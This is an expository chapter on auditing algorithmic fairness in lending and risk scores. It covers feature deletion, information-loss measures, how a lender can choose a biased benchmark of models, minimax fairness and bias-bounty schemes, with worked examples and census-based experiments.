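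### Three kinds of deletion

People often speak of removing "sensitive data" as if it were one act. In the two neighbourhoods, the effect depends heavily on which feature the bank removes:

| Deleted feature | Scores in Z afterwards | What nobody can check from the remaining data |
|---|---|---|
| Race (the protected attribute) | 5% or 55%, depending on income | Whether approval rates differ by race |
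| Neighbourhood (identifies a subgroup) | 5% or 55%, depending on income | Whether the bank treats Z differently |
| Income (predicts default within the subgroup) | 25% for everyone | Whether the bank is refusing good risks in Z |

Deleting race or neighbourhood leaves the decisions unchanged here, because only income affects default. But it makes oversight harder, because an auditor who wants approval rates by race must get the data elsewhere, and some laws restrict who may hold it. Deleting income harms applicants directly, and it also hides the harm, because income defines the subgroup that the bank treats unfairly.

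The protected attribute can be a useful predictor. In Broward County, women with a COMPAS score of seven reoffended less than 50% of the time, and men with the same score more than 60% of the time. Women with a seven reoffended about as often as men with a five. A court that relies on a gender-neutral score will therefore detain some women who are less dangerous than men it releases. Corbett-Davies and Goel report that this is why Wisconsin uses separate risk tools for men and women, and that the state's Supreme Court approved the practice on the grounds that it promotes accuracy.

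Losing a feature that identifies a subgroup can hide discrimination against it, as an example from Dwork and colleagues shows. Suppose an advertiser has to treat HIV-positive and HIV-negative people alike on average, and 5% of the HIV-positive people have AIDS. The advertiser could refuse everyone with AIDS and 5% of the HIV-negative people, which makes the refusal rate 5% in both groups. If the auditor's data records HIV status but not AIDS, the policy looks even-handed, although it excludes every person with AIDS.

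### How much a missing feature matters

Garg, Kim and Reingold (2019), in *Tracking and Improving Information in the Service of Fairness*, offer a way to measure what a score leaves out. For a calibrated score z on a group S, they define its information content as

I_S(z) = 1 − 4 × the average of z(1 − z) over S.

For a risk score z, the quantity z(1 − z) measures how uncertain the outcome is. It is zero when the score is 0% or 100% and largest at 50%. Information content falls as this uncertainty rises, from 1 for a score that is always right to 0 for a score of 50% for everyone. The information loss is the difference between the information content of the best possible predictor and that of the score in use.

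In Z, the neighbourhood score has an information content of 1 − 4 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.25. The score that uses income has 0.49, so the loss is 0.24. In Y, the content falls from 0.73 to 0.64, a loss of 0.09. Z therefore loses more than twice as much information as Y when income is dropped for everyone. In the bail example, the scores have an information content of 0.408 for black defendants and 0.36 for white ones. That difference is small, but 200 people are detained in one group and none in the other, so an auditor should also check how many people cross the cut-off.

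Garg and colleagues proved that more information helps if the new score refines the old one. A refinement gives different scores to people who had the same score but keeps their average unchanged, as when the 25% score in Z is split into 5% and 55%. For any fixed number of approvals, a lender that uses the refined score approves at least as many people who will repay and no more who will default. But the new score has to refine the old one within each group. Garg and colleagues construct a case in which the new score is better for the population as a whole but loses all the information the old score contained about one group.

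The measure's one serious weakness is that nobody knows the best possible predictor. If scores for one group bunch together, its members may be harder to predict, or someone may have lost or discarded information about them. Garg and colleagues concede that telling these explanations apart can be difficult or impossible, but they still recommend comparing information content across groups. A large gap is a good reason to ask what data the decision-maker had, but it isn't evidence of wrongdoing.

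In *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) proved a more general result about dropping features. In their model, a college or employer ranks applicants by a true measure of quality that doesn't depend on group membership, but fewer members of a disadvantaged group have the features that earn high marks. To simplify the ranking, the institution ignores some features and gives everyone who matches on the rest the same average mark. Some more complicated ranking always does at least as well on both the quality of those admitted and the disadvantaged group's share of places, and does strictly better on both at some admission rates. They construct such a ranking by separating out disadvantaged applicants who are better than the average mark they share, or advantaged applicants who are worse.

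Their other result is that leaving information out can create an incentive to discriminate. Suppose a college stops reading application essays, and half of the advantaged applicants but only a fifth of the disadvantaged ones write strong essays. When the college read the essays, an applicant's background added no information. Without them, background helps predict how good an applicant's essay would have been, so a college that wants the best students has a reason to mark disadvantaged applicants down. A disadvantaged student with an excellent essay can't submit it, and the college also assumes that she would have written a poor one.

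A field experiment by Agan and Starr, which Kleinberg and Mullainathan cite, fits this pattern. To help people with convictions, some US localities adopted "ban-the-box" rules, which stop employers from asking job applicants about criminal records. Racial disparities in callbacks then increased significantly. One of the main interpretations is that employers who could no longer see a record relied more on race, which may have harmed black applicants without convictions.

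### Reasons to drop a feature

None of this means that decision-makers should use every fact they can get. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues, 2021) examines the opposite approach, in which a regulator filters or transforms data so that nobody can discriminate with what remains. It proves that no fixed filter can guarantee equal approval rates for every pool of applicants, unless it removes so much that everybody looks the same. For any rule that approves some people and refuses others, someone can assemble a pool that consists half of people from one group whom the rule approves, and half of people from the other group whom it refuses.

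But they also proved that each additional feature gives a malicious user at least as much room to discriminate as before, and sometimes far more. Two yes-or-no features might match for every black applicant and differ for every white one. Together they would identify each applicant's race, even though either feature alone may reveal nothing about it. Giving the bank in the example more data about applicants is therefore a poor remedy if the bank is malicious.

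When a user cares only about accuracy, adding a feature can widen or narrow the gap in error rates between groups. Lechner and colleagues built an example with twelve people and a feature unrelated to either group membership or the outcome. Adding it to one set of features raised the gap from zero to a third, while adding it to another set lowered the gap from a sixth to zero. This is compatible with Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem, which shows that some better ranking exists but not that restoring any particular feature will produce it. An auditor therefore can't judge a deletion by looking at the feature alone.

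Cost is a common reason for leaving features out. Fuller criminal histories would improve predictions of reoffending, but collecting them takes money and cooperation between jurisdictions. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that a short list of features often provides most of the predictive power, and that simple models can be easier to trust and may work better in new places. But "most of the predictive power" usually refers to the whole population, and a feature that adds little overall may matter a great deal within one small group. A decision-maker who leaves out features because of cost should therefore measure the loss in predictive power for each group.

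Privacy can justify deleting information even when accuracy suffers. Dwork and colleagues discuss newspaper reports of life insurers experimenting with using food purchases and exercise habits as signs of disease. An insurer that refused to use such data would have less informative scores, but many of its customers would probably be grateful.

Legal bans are harder to assess. Explicit use of race raises legal problems in the United States, and designers commonly drop features that predict less well for one group than another. Corbett-Davies and colleagues say that dropping them may be reasonable in practice but warn that it can accidentally produce the effects of redlining. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's work suggests that a ban on one feature is safer if someone also checks that decision-makers haven't started using group membership in its place.

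### What an auditor needs

Dwork and colleagues, crediting the computer scientist Boaz Barak, observe that an auditor can judge a model by data that the model never had. Lechner and colleagues' warning about malicious users applies to the data a model uses, not the data an auditor can see. An auditor who adds income back in a test gives the bank no new power over applicants.

An auditor should therefore ask for a list of every feature the decision-maker considered, the reason for dropping each one it left out, and any test of how dropping it affected accuracy. Access to the model alone is not enough. In *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026), an auditor sends a model carefully chosen inputs from a pool of records and studies the answers, assuming that the owner may alter them to hide disparities. This is a demanding test of the existing model, but if the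 records omit income, the auditor's queries cannot distinguish between residents of Z with different incomes.

Once the auditor has the dropped feature, they can use it to divide people who received the same score and compare the groups' outcomes. In Z, dividing by income would show default rates of 5% and 55% among applicants who all scored 25%. The auditor can then refit the model with income and count how many applicants cross the cut-off. Here, 600 applicants in Z would gain a loan and 100 in Y would lose one.

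Redlining is harder to detect than the bail scheme. The bail decision-maker releases every white defendant, so the courts will learn which of them reoffend, and an auditor with their true arrest records can show that the score ignored a predictor. The bank refuses everyone in Z, so it never learns who would have repaid. To test its score, an auditor needs repayment records from before the policy, from other lenders, or from a trial in which the bank lends to some people it would normally refuse.

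Noise in a feature is harder to find than deletion, because the feature still appears on the list. The auditor has to compare a sample of the stored records with their originals, such as court files or payslips. If nobody collected the feature, the auditor could collect it for a few hundred people and see whether it matters before asking the decision-maker to collect it for everyone.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues ran a limited version of such a test on COMPAS. They fitted a standard model to the Broward County records, using every available feature except race. On defendants whose records were not used to fit it, the model ranked a reoffender above a non-reoffender 75% of the time, compared with 73% for COMPAS. So the COMPAS scores did not capture all the usable information. But the gap is small and could have arisen without any intent to discriminate, because COMPAS reports only whole numbers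 from 1 to 10 and its developer did not train it specifically for Broward County. Adding race did not improve the researchers' model.

According to a 2017 paper, there was no evidence that organisations had intentionally ignored relevant information when building risk scores. This offers only limited reassurance about the scores then in use, because the same paper argues that scores and outcomes alone could not expose a modern version of redlining, which it describes as a deliberate use of coarse information. A company's own development records would be better evidence of intent. They might show, for instance, that analysts tested income, found that it helped applicants in one neighbourhood, and then removed it without giving a reason.

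## A lender whose benchmark contains only bad models for one group

A lender can weaken the guarantee through the choice of H, the set of models an auditor compares with the deployed one, even if it keeps all its data and every group in G. The hypothetical lending case below shows how.

### A benchmark of credit-file rules

Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants in group B, who are recent immigrants, and 1,000 others in group A. H contains eleven rules of the form "approve if the credit file is at least t years old", with t running from 5 to 15. Everyone in A has a file of at least five years, and the best of the eleven rules errs on 10% of them. Everyone in B has a file of less than five years, so all eleven rules refuse the whole group. But 600 of the 1,000 would repay, so every rule errs on 60% of B. (The example assumes that somebody knows what the refused applicants would have done.)

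The lender deploys the rule that is best for A. That rule has a 60% loss on B, the lowest of any model in H, so the lender meets the multi-group guarantee without needing any allowance. G includes both groups, and H looks neutral because a minimum credit history sounds like an ordinary business rule and mentions no group.

Now add two rules to H. One approves everyone, and the other approves applicants with a record of regular rent payments.

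| Rule | Error on A | Error on B | Error on everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best credit-file rule (deployed) | 10% | 60% | 35% |
| Approve everyone | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| Rent-payment rule | 25% | 12% | 18.5% |
| Credit-file rule for A, rent rule for B | 10% | 12% | 11% |

Adding "approve everyone" lowers the benchmark for B from 60% to 40%, and adding the rent rule lowers it to 12%. The deployed model has not changed, but it now falls short of the benchmark by 48 points.

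A parity test would catch this crude version of the trick, because the lender approves nobody in B. The loss alone is also suspicious, because unpredictability can't explain an error rate above 50% when there are only two possible outcomes. Reversing every decision would bring the rate below 50%.

A different loss would make the trick harder to spot. If a default costs the lender four times as much as a lost customer, refusing all of B costs 600 units and approving all of B costs 1,600. The refusals then pass even with "approve everyone" in H. They fail only if H contains the rent rule, whose 120 errors cost at most 480 units.

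### Why averaging over everyone can sacrifice a group

The multi-group guarantee extends an older goal, agnostic learning, in which the learner tries to find a model whose error on the whole population is within ε of the best model's error in H. The usual method is to pick the model in H with the fewest errors on the training records. With all thirteen rules available, this method picks the rent rule, which errs on 25% of A even though another rule in H errs on only 10% of A.

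Which group suffers depends on the groups' sizes. If B made up 5% of applicants, the credit-file rule would be wrong about 12.5% of all applicants and the rent rule about 24%. The learner would choose the credit-file rule, which refuses every applicant in B. The multi-group guarantee would rule out that choice, but only because H now contains better rules for B.

### Learning one applicant at a time

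Blum and Lykouris studied a version in which applicants arrive one by one and future applicants need not resemble past ones. Their algorithm treats each pair of a group and a rule as an "expert" that is awake only when an applicant belongs to its group. For each applicant, the algorithm picks at random among the awake experts, favouring those that have done better than the algorithm while awake. After T_g applicants from group g, the average shortfall against that group's best rule is at most about √(log N / T_g), where N is the number of experts, so this bound halves when the group has four times as many applicants.

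A lender never learns whether the people it refuses would have repaid, so Blum and Lykouris have the algorithm approve some applicants at random, which reduces its accuracy. One of their three methods multiplies the bound on the shortfall by the sixth root of the total number of applicants, or ten for a million applicants. Another avoids this factor, but its bound grows exponentially with the number of groups.

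With the lender's original H, these random approvals would not help B directly, because the algorithm would still use credit-file rules for everyone else. But about 60% of the B applicants approved at random would repay, and an auditor who saw those records would know that the benchmark was bad.

### Which losses allow a solution

For some losses, no model can satisfy overlapping groups at once. According to Rothblum and Yona, the losses that guarantee a solution for every H and every G are those for which the best prediction for a person depends only on that person's features and chance of the outcome, not on who else is in the population. They call such a loss f-proper, where f is the function that turns the features and the chance into the best prediction. For the plain error rate, f outputs "approve" for anyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying. The result assumes that each person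 has a single best prediction.

One direction of the proof uses the familiar argument that the best possible predictor meets the guarantee whatever G and H contain. For the other direction, let G contain the whole population and each type of person as a separate group. If the individually best predictions don't minimise the loss for the whole population, any model must fall short either on the population or on one of the single-type groups.

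For f-proper losses that a sample can estimate reliably, Rothblum and Yona also gave a learning algorithm:

1. For each group g in G and model h in H, build a test that takes a batch of records with their outcomes and predicted probabilities. The test keeps the members of g, turns the probabilities into decisions using f, and accepts if the loss of those decisions is at most slightly above that of h.
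2. Train a predictor until none of the tests can tell real outcomes from outcomes simulated with the predictor's own probabilities. Rothblum, Yona and three colleagues had introduced this goal, outcome indistinguishability, in 2020.
3. In the simulation the predicted probabilities are correct by construction, so the decisions are the best possible and every test almost always accepts.
4. Since the tests behave nearly the same way on real outcomes, they accept there too. The decisions therefore do almost as well as every h on every g.

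With the lender's original H, a badly wrong predictor can pass all these tests. Suppose it gives everyone in B a 10% chance of repaying, when 60% of them would. A lender using these predictions refuses everyone in B, as does every rule in H. The predictor's decisions therefore have the same loss on B as any rule in H, whatever the outcomes are, so the predictor passes every test for B.

### Simpler algorithms and tighter bounds

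*Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning* (Tosh and Hsu, 2021) gives a simpler method called Prepend. It starts with the best overall model in H. It then searches for the group and model with the largest shortfall beyond the allowance, and puts the instruction "if the applicant is in this group, use this model" at the front of a list. It repeats the search until no such pair remains. Each new instruction lowers the overall error by at least a fixed amount, so the process must end.

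With all thirteen rules, Prepend starts with the rent rule and finds a 15-point shortfall on A. It adds "if in A, use the credit-file rule", reaches the last row of the table, and stops. With the original eleven rules, it starts with the credit-file rule, finds no shortfall anywhere, and stops immediately. The lender could truthfully report that it had run a proven fairness algorithm, which found nothing to correct.

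Prepend is simpler than a second algorithm that Tosh and Hsu built from sleeping experts, but it needs more data. Halving ε takes about eight times as many records with Prepend, compared with four times for the second algorithm. However, a person can read Prepend's list from top to bottom, while the second algorithm produces a complicated random mixture of models.

In work published in 2026, Okoroafor showed that a learner can reach the four-times rate with a manageable number of calls to a search routine, and that no learner can do much better, even with unlimited computing power. This narrows the gap between methods that are simple to compute and methods that make the best use of data. The lower bound assumes, among other things, that H contains a rule and its exact opposite. The lender's original H has no such pair; if it did, the benchmark error could not exceed 50% for any group.

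Learning takes less data when H contains a perfect rule for every group, a condition known as group-realizability. Tosh and Hsu fit one rule to each group and decide each applicant's case by a vote among the rules for all of that applicant's groups. Halving ε then only doubles the data needed. *Group-realizable multi-group learning by minimizing empirical risk* (Ardeshir, Deng and colleagues, 2026) extends roughly this rate to infinite families of groups of limited complexity. Its direct method searches for rules that fit the data and agree wherever groups overlap. The paper proves that this search is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm is likely to solve it in general.

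Bergam, Deng and Hsu (2026), in *A One-Inclusion Graph Approach to Multi-Group Learning*, tightened the bounds further. They also showed that protecting all groups at once can take somewhat more data than protecting one group chosen without looking at the sample.

Some theorems assume group-realizability, the only condition in this work that requires H to be good for every group. The general theorems hold for any H, including the worst, so an engineer can apply them to whatever models are available. But the lender's use of an optimal algorithm gives an applicant in B no reassurance, because the algorithm is optimal only relative to the lender's eleven rules.

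### An absolute limit on each group's loss

An auditor could leave H out of the test and limit each group's loss directly. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) proposes "minimum rate constraints", which cap the harm to each group at a set level instead of equalising it across groups. Under this cap, a lender gains nothing by making its predictions worse for the better-served group. With a cap of 20% error, the model that refuses everyone in B fails, whatever H contains.

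The effect of a cap depends on which harm it covers. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) points out that this approach leaves open whether the minimum standard applies to approvals, to the share of good borrowers approved, or to something else. A lender could meet a minimum approval rate of 30% by approving 300 members of B at random. On average, 120 of them would default, and the error rate on B would fall only from 60% to 54%. A cap on the false positive rate alone would not protect B, because a lender could meet it by approving nobody in B.

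Someone also has to choose the level. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) compares this to stakeholders and data scientists agreeing on an acceptable detection rate for early cancer. But a single level works badly when some groups are harder to predict than others. A cap of 40% would let the lender approve everyone in B and ignore rent payments. Even the rent rule could not meet a cap of 10%, and the lender might respond by avoiding applicants like those in B.

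A cap is attractive mainly because it is easy to check, since the auditor has to estimate only one loss per group. A measured error rate of 12% has a margin either way of about 2 points in a group of 1,000 members and about 9 points in a group of 50.

### Minimising the worst group's loss

Minimax fairness doesn't require choosing a number, because it seeks the model whose highest group loss is as low as possible. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, find this model through a game like the one between a learner and an auditor in Kearns and colleagues, except that a "regulator" gives more weight to groups with high errors. The result is again a lottery over models in H. Diana and colleagues point out that no group does worse under the minimax solution than under a model with equal error rates.

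The search is still limited to H. If each of the eleven credit-file rules errs on less than 60% of A, they all have the same highest group loss, B's 60%, and minimax fairness gives no reason to prefer one to another. The lender could choose the rule that is worst for A without helping B. A second version of the procedure avoids this by minimising overall error while capping each group's error. With the lender's H, however, no cap below 60% is achievable, and the lender would at least have to explain that number.

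With all thirteen rules, the best lottery uses the rent rule about 79% of the time and the credit-file rule otherwise, and both groups have an error rate of about 22%. That is much worse than the 10% and 12% in the last row of the table, because the lottery treats applicants from both groups alike. Diana and colleagues see it as an advantage that their models don't need protected attributes as inputs, since the law can forbid using them in areas such as credit. The lender could avoid the problem by applying the rent rule to anyone whose credit file is less than five years old, but that combined rule is not in H either.

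Minimax fairness can also give too much weight to a group just because its outcomes are hard to predict. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, give an example that can be put in terms of two groups. In one group the outcome is always 0.1, and in the other it is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The learner must use a single estimate for both groups, either 0.3 or 0.6, and the loss is squared error.

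| Estimate | Loss, predictable group | Loss, unpredictable group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

Minimax fairness selects 0.6 because its highest group loss is 0.26 rather than 0.29. This choice lowers the unpredictable group's loss by 0.03 and raises the predictable group's loss by 0.21, even though 0.25 of the unpredictable group's loss is unavoidable.

Agarwal and Zhang propose minimising the largest regret instead, where regret is a group's loss minus the lowest loss that any model in the class achieves for it. This selects 0.3. But the result depends on the class again, as another of their examples shows:

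| Model | Loss, group 1 | Loss, group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 3 | Just over 0.5 | 0.4 |

Minimising regret selects model 2, although Agarwal and Zhang consider model 3 arguably the right choice. If we remove model 1, group 1's benchmark rises from 0 to 0.5, and the method selects model 3. A decision-maker could therefore harm group 2 by adding to the class a model that nobody intends to use. An auditor who checks only for missing models would overlook this.

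Small groups are also a problem for minimax methods. Diana and colleagues found that the reliability of their guarantee on new data depends mainly on the number of records from the smallest group. *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise* (2023) shows that if a group's share of the data is about as small as the share of records an attacker can corrupt, the attacker can always force a high error rate on that group. A minimax method could then choose the model for everyone based on one group's bad records.

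### Comparison with the best possible predictor

Subtracting the loss of the best possible predictor would remove the unavoidable part of each group's error without relying on H. *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Subgroups* (2024) measures regret this way. But the best possible loss is unknown here, as it was for the information-loss measure of Garg and colleagues.

*Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness* (2024) presents a training method that adapts to unknown differences in noise between groups. The method could help a well-meaning lender build a better model, but an auditor would still need an estimate of the loss achievable for B.

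A lower bound on the best possible loss for B is also much harder to establish than an upper bound. Any model tested on B gives an upper bound, and the rent rule gives one of 12%. If 100 applicants have identical records and 70 repay, any fixed rule errs on at least 30 of them, but identical records are common only when the lender records little about each person. If it recorded only the length of the credit file, and length made no difference below five years, the best possible error for B would be 40%, and approving everyone would meet the standard.

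Suppose a third group, C, has a 40% error rate under "approve everyone", and years of research have never brought it below 38%. If H contains "approve everyone" but not the rent rule, and the lender approves everyone in B and C, its compliance report shows a loss of 40% and a shortfall of zero for both groups. A reader can't tell from the report that B has a bad benchmark, while C is probably just hard to predict.

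### Adding more models to the benchmark

The most direct remedy is to add models to H, and a shortage of data is usually not a good reason to avoid doing so. In the bound for Tosh and Hsu's sleeping-experts algorithm, the number of records required grows with the logarithm of the number of models. With A, B and "everyone" in G and a 5% chance of failure, going from 11 models to 13 takes about 3% more records, and going from 11 to a million takes less than three times as many.

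Computation is a more serious obstacle. Okoroafor proved that even when the groups and the models can each be searched efficiently, there is not always an efficient way to search for the worst pair of group and model.

Adding models also doesn't help if they all use the same uninformative feature. The lender could add every possible decision tree based on credit file length, and the benchmark for B would stay at 40% if length makes no difference below five years. The rent rule improves the benchmark because it uses new information.

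Adding a model can even increase the loss. Blum and Lykouris constructed a case with two groups, the whole population and half of it, in which a standard sleeping-experts algorithm has an average loss of about 10%. Adding a rule for the whole population, with a loss of 20% everywhere, raises the algorithm's average loss to at least 15%. The new rule has a lower overall loss than an existing rule that makes no mistakes on one half of the population and is always wrong on the other. The algorithm therefore relies on the new rule too often where the existing one is perfect. The guarantee still holds, because 15% is below 20%. Running a separate algorithm for every combination of group memberships solves the problem, but the number of combinations can double with each added group.

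None of these standards can prove that a benchmark is good, so an auditor has to judge how hard anyone has tried to beat it. If the lender tried only credit-file rules, its failure to find a better model for B is weak evidence that the benchmark is good. The evidence is stronger if outside challengers also failed, or if the lender made the kind of search for alternatives that US discrimination law can call for, especially if that search included features the lender doesn't normally use.

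The auditor can start with checks that take less work. The lender should report each group's actual loss alongside its shortfall, and H should always include "approve everyone" and "refuse everyone". If a group has a high loss, the auditor should then ask for at least one model that uses new information.

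## Bias bounties: letting outsiders name the group and the better model

The lender with eleven credit-file rules passed its test because nobody could add the rent rule to its benchmark. Software companies already run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* (Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth, 2022) adapts the idea to unfair models by letting anyone name a group that a deployed model serves badly and submit a better model for that group. Challengers add these groups and models to G and H over time, so the decision-maker doesn't write either list.

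### What a challenger submits

A submission is a pair (g, h), where g is a rule that picks out a group from the recorded features and h is a model. The pair is a certificate of sub-optimality for the deployed model f, with parameters μ and Δ, if

share of the population in g ≥ μ, and L_g(f) − L_g(h) ≥ Δ.

The group must therefore be large enough, and h must beat f on it by a large enough margin. It doesn't matter how badly h does on everyone else.

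Challengers have to submit a rule that defines the group because a list of people the model got wrong would prove little. The lender can test a rule on records the challenger has never seen.

Outsiders have to submit a better model because some groups are hard to predict. Globus-Harris and colleagues give the example of blurry images, on which no model does well. No one could tell from the lender's compliance report whether a group was hard to predict or had a bad benchmark. A challenger who submits the rent rule can show that the errors on B are avoidable.

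A certificate exists for every model that falls short of the best possible predictor, but someone still has to find it. Building h, the better model, also takes skill, so the researchers suggest software that would automatically train a model for any group a challenger names.

### How each accepted pair changes the model

The update rule uses h for anyone in g and the current model for everyone else. Tosh and Hsu's Prepend algorithm uses the same rule, which the two teams discovered independently. Prepend searches fixed lists of groups and models, whereas challengers in a bounty can search wherever they like.

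Suppose a challenger submits group B with the rent rule. B is half of the applicants, so μ is 0.5. The error on B falls from 60% to 12%, so Δ is 0.48. Nothing changes for group A, and the overall error falls by 0.5 × 0.48 = 0.24, from 35% to 11%.

The same arithmetic works for any certificate. Predictions outside the group don't change and the average loss inside it falls by at least Δ, so the overall loss falls by at least μΔ. Helping a group therefore never reduces overall accuracy. This is possible because the model grows with each update and doesn't have to stay within a fixed class.

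If the lender accepts only pairs with μΔ of at least ε, the number of updates is limited because the loss can't fall below zero. A model that starts with a loss of ℓ can have at most ℓ/ε updates, and never more than 1/ε. With ε at 0.02, the lender's original model can have at most 17 updates. This also caps the total reward. If the lender pays $1,000 for each percentage point of overall improvement, the challenger who submits the rent rule earns $24,000, and all challengers together can earn at most $35,000.

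When the submissions dry up, the model satisfies the multi-group guarantee for every pair that the challengers were able to find.

### Checking many submissions against the same records

The lender tests submissions on held-out records that challengers can't see. But if thousands of people submit pairs and adjust them after each result, some will eventually pass by luck.

To prevent this, the scheme tells challengers only whether it accepted a pair, and it accepts a pair only if μΔ on the held-out records is at least three-quarters of ε. Since there can be only a few acceptances, the replies are almost all refusals and reveal little about the records. For up to U submissions, Globus-Harris and colleagues proved that the following number of held-out records is enough:

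n ≥ 65 ln(2U/δ) / ε³.

With probability 1 − δ, every accepted pair then has a true μΔ of at least ε/2, and every rejected pair has a true μΔ of at most ε. Because an accepted pair's μΔ may be as low as ε/2, the limit on updates doubles to 2/ε.

With ε at 0.02, δ at 5% and a thousand submissions, the formula requires about 86 million records. Allowing a million submissions raises that only to about 142 million, but halving ε for more precision multiplies the requirement by eight. Few lenders have that much data, so a real contest would probably have to run without the full guarantee.

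Adding random noise to the checks would reduce the number of records required, because each reply would depend less on any single record. Globus-Harris and colleagues note that the reduction could be a factor of √(1/ε), or about seven here. *Shaky Prepend* (Zhang, Hsu and Balakrishnan, 2026) proves a gain of this kind for a noisy version of Prepend, in which halving the allowance takes about 5.7 times as many records. But the theorem assumes finite lists of groups and models, which an open contest does not have.

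### Repairing earlier groups

Groups overlap, so an update for one can harm another. Suppose 400 of the lender's 2,000 applicants are self-employed, 300 in A and 100 in B. After the rent-rule update, the model is wrong about 90 of the 300 in A and 10 of the 100 in B. A second challenger submits a model for the self-employed that is wrong about only 10 of those in A but 50 of those in B.

| | Errors in A | Errors in B | Errors among the self-employed | Overall error |
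|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the rent-rule update | 100 | 120 | 100 | 11% |
| After the self-employed update | 20 | 160 | 60 | 9% |
| After the repair | 20 | 120 | 20 | 7% |

The second pair has a μΔ of 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.02, so it passes, but it adds 40 errors in B. To catch such increases, the scheme resubmits every earlier group with every earlier version of the model after each acceptance. Here the previous version was better for B, so the scheme adds a new first line to the list: "if in B, use the previous version".

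After repairs, a named group's error can exceed its lowest earlier level by at most ε/μ. That limit is 4 points for B, but 40 points for a group that makes up 5% of applicants, which is hardly any protection.

### Experiments on census data

Globus-Harris and colleagues used US census records to test the scheme on tasks such as predicting employment in New York (196,966 people) and income in Oregon (21,918). They started with a deliberately crude model, then introduced 11 groups defined by race, sex or age, each with a decision tree trained only on that group.

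Once a group had entered the list, its error never rose. This was close to guaranteed, because the researchers measured errors on the same held-out records that they used to accept and repair updates. Groups' errors usually fell even before anyone named them, but a bounty can also harm an unnamed group. In Oregon, the error for Native Americans rose significantly when the model incorporated updates for young and middle-aged people. The repair step could not prevent this because no one had yet submitted Native Americans as a group.

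The order of submissions also mattered. The researchers ran the New York task twice with the same 11 groups in different orders. The updates for men and for women passed in one run and failed in the other. The final models' overall errors differed by only 0.04 percentage points, but their errors for black New Yorkers differed by 6.5 points. That group had about 4,800 held-out records, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. A challenger who had both final models could submit the better one for black New Yorkers as a new certificate against the other, but a real contest runs in only one order and produces only one of them.

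The researchers also replaced the challengers with a program that searches for the most valuable pair of a group and a better model for it. Across 13 states, it usually stopped after two to five rounds. Its errors on the 11 groups averaged 1.8 points higher than when the researchers introduced those groups by name.

### Two class competitions

In spring 2022, 83 students in 36 teams tried the scheme in a class at the University of Pennsylvania. Each team worked on its own copy of a model. One of the most successful teams made 15 accepted updates, which cut the overall error from 28.0% to 16.7%. These are some of them:

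| Update | Group | Share of people | Group error before | Group error after | Overall error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Men | 52.4% | 28.7% | 17.3% | 22.0% |
| 2 | Women | 47.6% | 27.2% | 16.6% | 17.0% |
| 4 | Over-30s working unpaid in a family business | 0.2% | 22.6% | 14.5% | 16.9% |
| 15 | People picked out by a program trained on the model's errors | 0.09% | 56.0% | 32.0% | 16.7% |

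The first two updates cover everyone, so they replaced the starting model, and they account for 97% of the improvement. The last update's large drop in error could well be luck, because its percentages are consistent with a group of only 25 held-out records, with errors falling from 14 to 8. To save time, the organisers had left out the protection against overfitting and showed teams their held-out errors even for rejected pairs.

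The most successful teams combined their own judgement with automated searches and outperformed teams that relied on algorithms alone. This is some evidence for inviting people to take part, though the researchers call the event preliminary and report it informally.

*Diversified Ensembling* (Globus-Harris, Harrison and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger contest from 2023, in which 139 students also competed to improve a single shared model. The model predicted incomes in southern US states from 485,906 census records. The teams submitted 6,914 pairs, and the shared model accepted 20 updates from 11 teams. Pooling everyone's work helped only slightly, as the shared model's final error was about 0.01% lower than that of the best single team's model. The starting model was already fairly accurate, which left less room for improvement.

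One team submitted 3,137 pairs by brute force and held up the queue for everyone else. The organisers recommend a daily limit on submissions, which seems sensible but would also let whoever runs a bounty restrict how much criticism outsiders can submit.

The students' choices show that an open invitation doesn't ensure that small groups get attention. About 2.3% of people in the data had hearing difficulty, but all 95 submissions that used the hearing-difficulty column, from 22 teams, targeted people *without* it. The students may have misread the column, because the census codes "yes" as 1 and "no" as 2.

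Many students also chose groups that face pay discrimination, such as women and African Americans, expecting the model to do badly on them. But this kind of bounty rewards people for finding bad predictions rather than injustice, and a model can predict unjustly low pay accurately.

### Bounty programmes outside the classroom

Kucenko, Dennler and He (2025), in *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties*, searched for programmes that pay outsiders to report bias and found five, all run by US organisations:

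| Organiser | Year | Who could enter | What they worked on | Prizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 2021 | Anyone with an account on a security platform | Twitter's image-cropping model | $7,000 |
| Bias Buccaneers, a nonprofit | 2022 | No known restrictions | Images of synthetic faces, for training new models | $16,000 |
| US Department of Defense | 2024 | People in the US | An open-source language model, through a chat window | $24,000 |
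| Bugcrowd, a security company | 2024 | Security researchers it trusts | Language models chosen by its clients | Varies |
| Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit | 2024 | Anyone for two contests, adults who signed a waiver for another | Datasets | About $10,000 per contest |

None of the five, as the survey describes them, used accepted pairs to repair a deployed model. Most were contests with judges or a fixed test. An advantage of judges is that they can recognise harms that no loss function measures. The winner of the Defense Department's contest reported that the language model discriminated against pregnant women and tended to assume that senior officers were men. Either finding would be hard to express as a group and a more accurate model for it.

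Twitter is the only company in the survey that opened its own tool to this kind of challenge. It risked little by doing so, because users had already complained publicly about the cropping model and Twitter had partly retired it. A critic at the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch called it a "relatively unimportant algorithm" and pointed out that the systems behind the timeline and targeted advertising stayed closed. A company can avoid embarrassment more easily by choosing which of its models outsiders may test than by rigging a benchmark.

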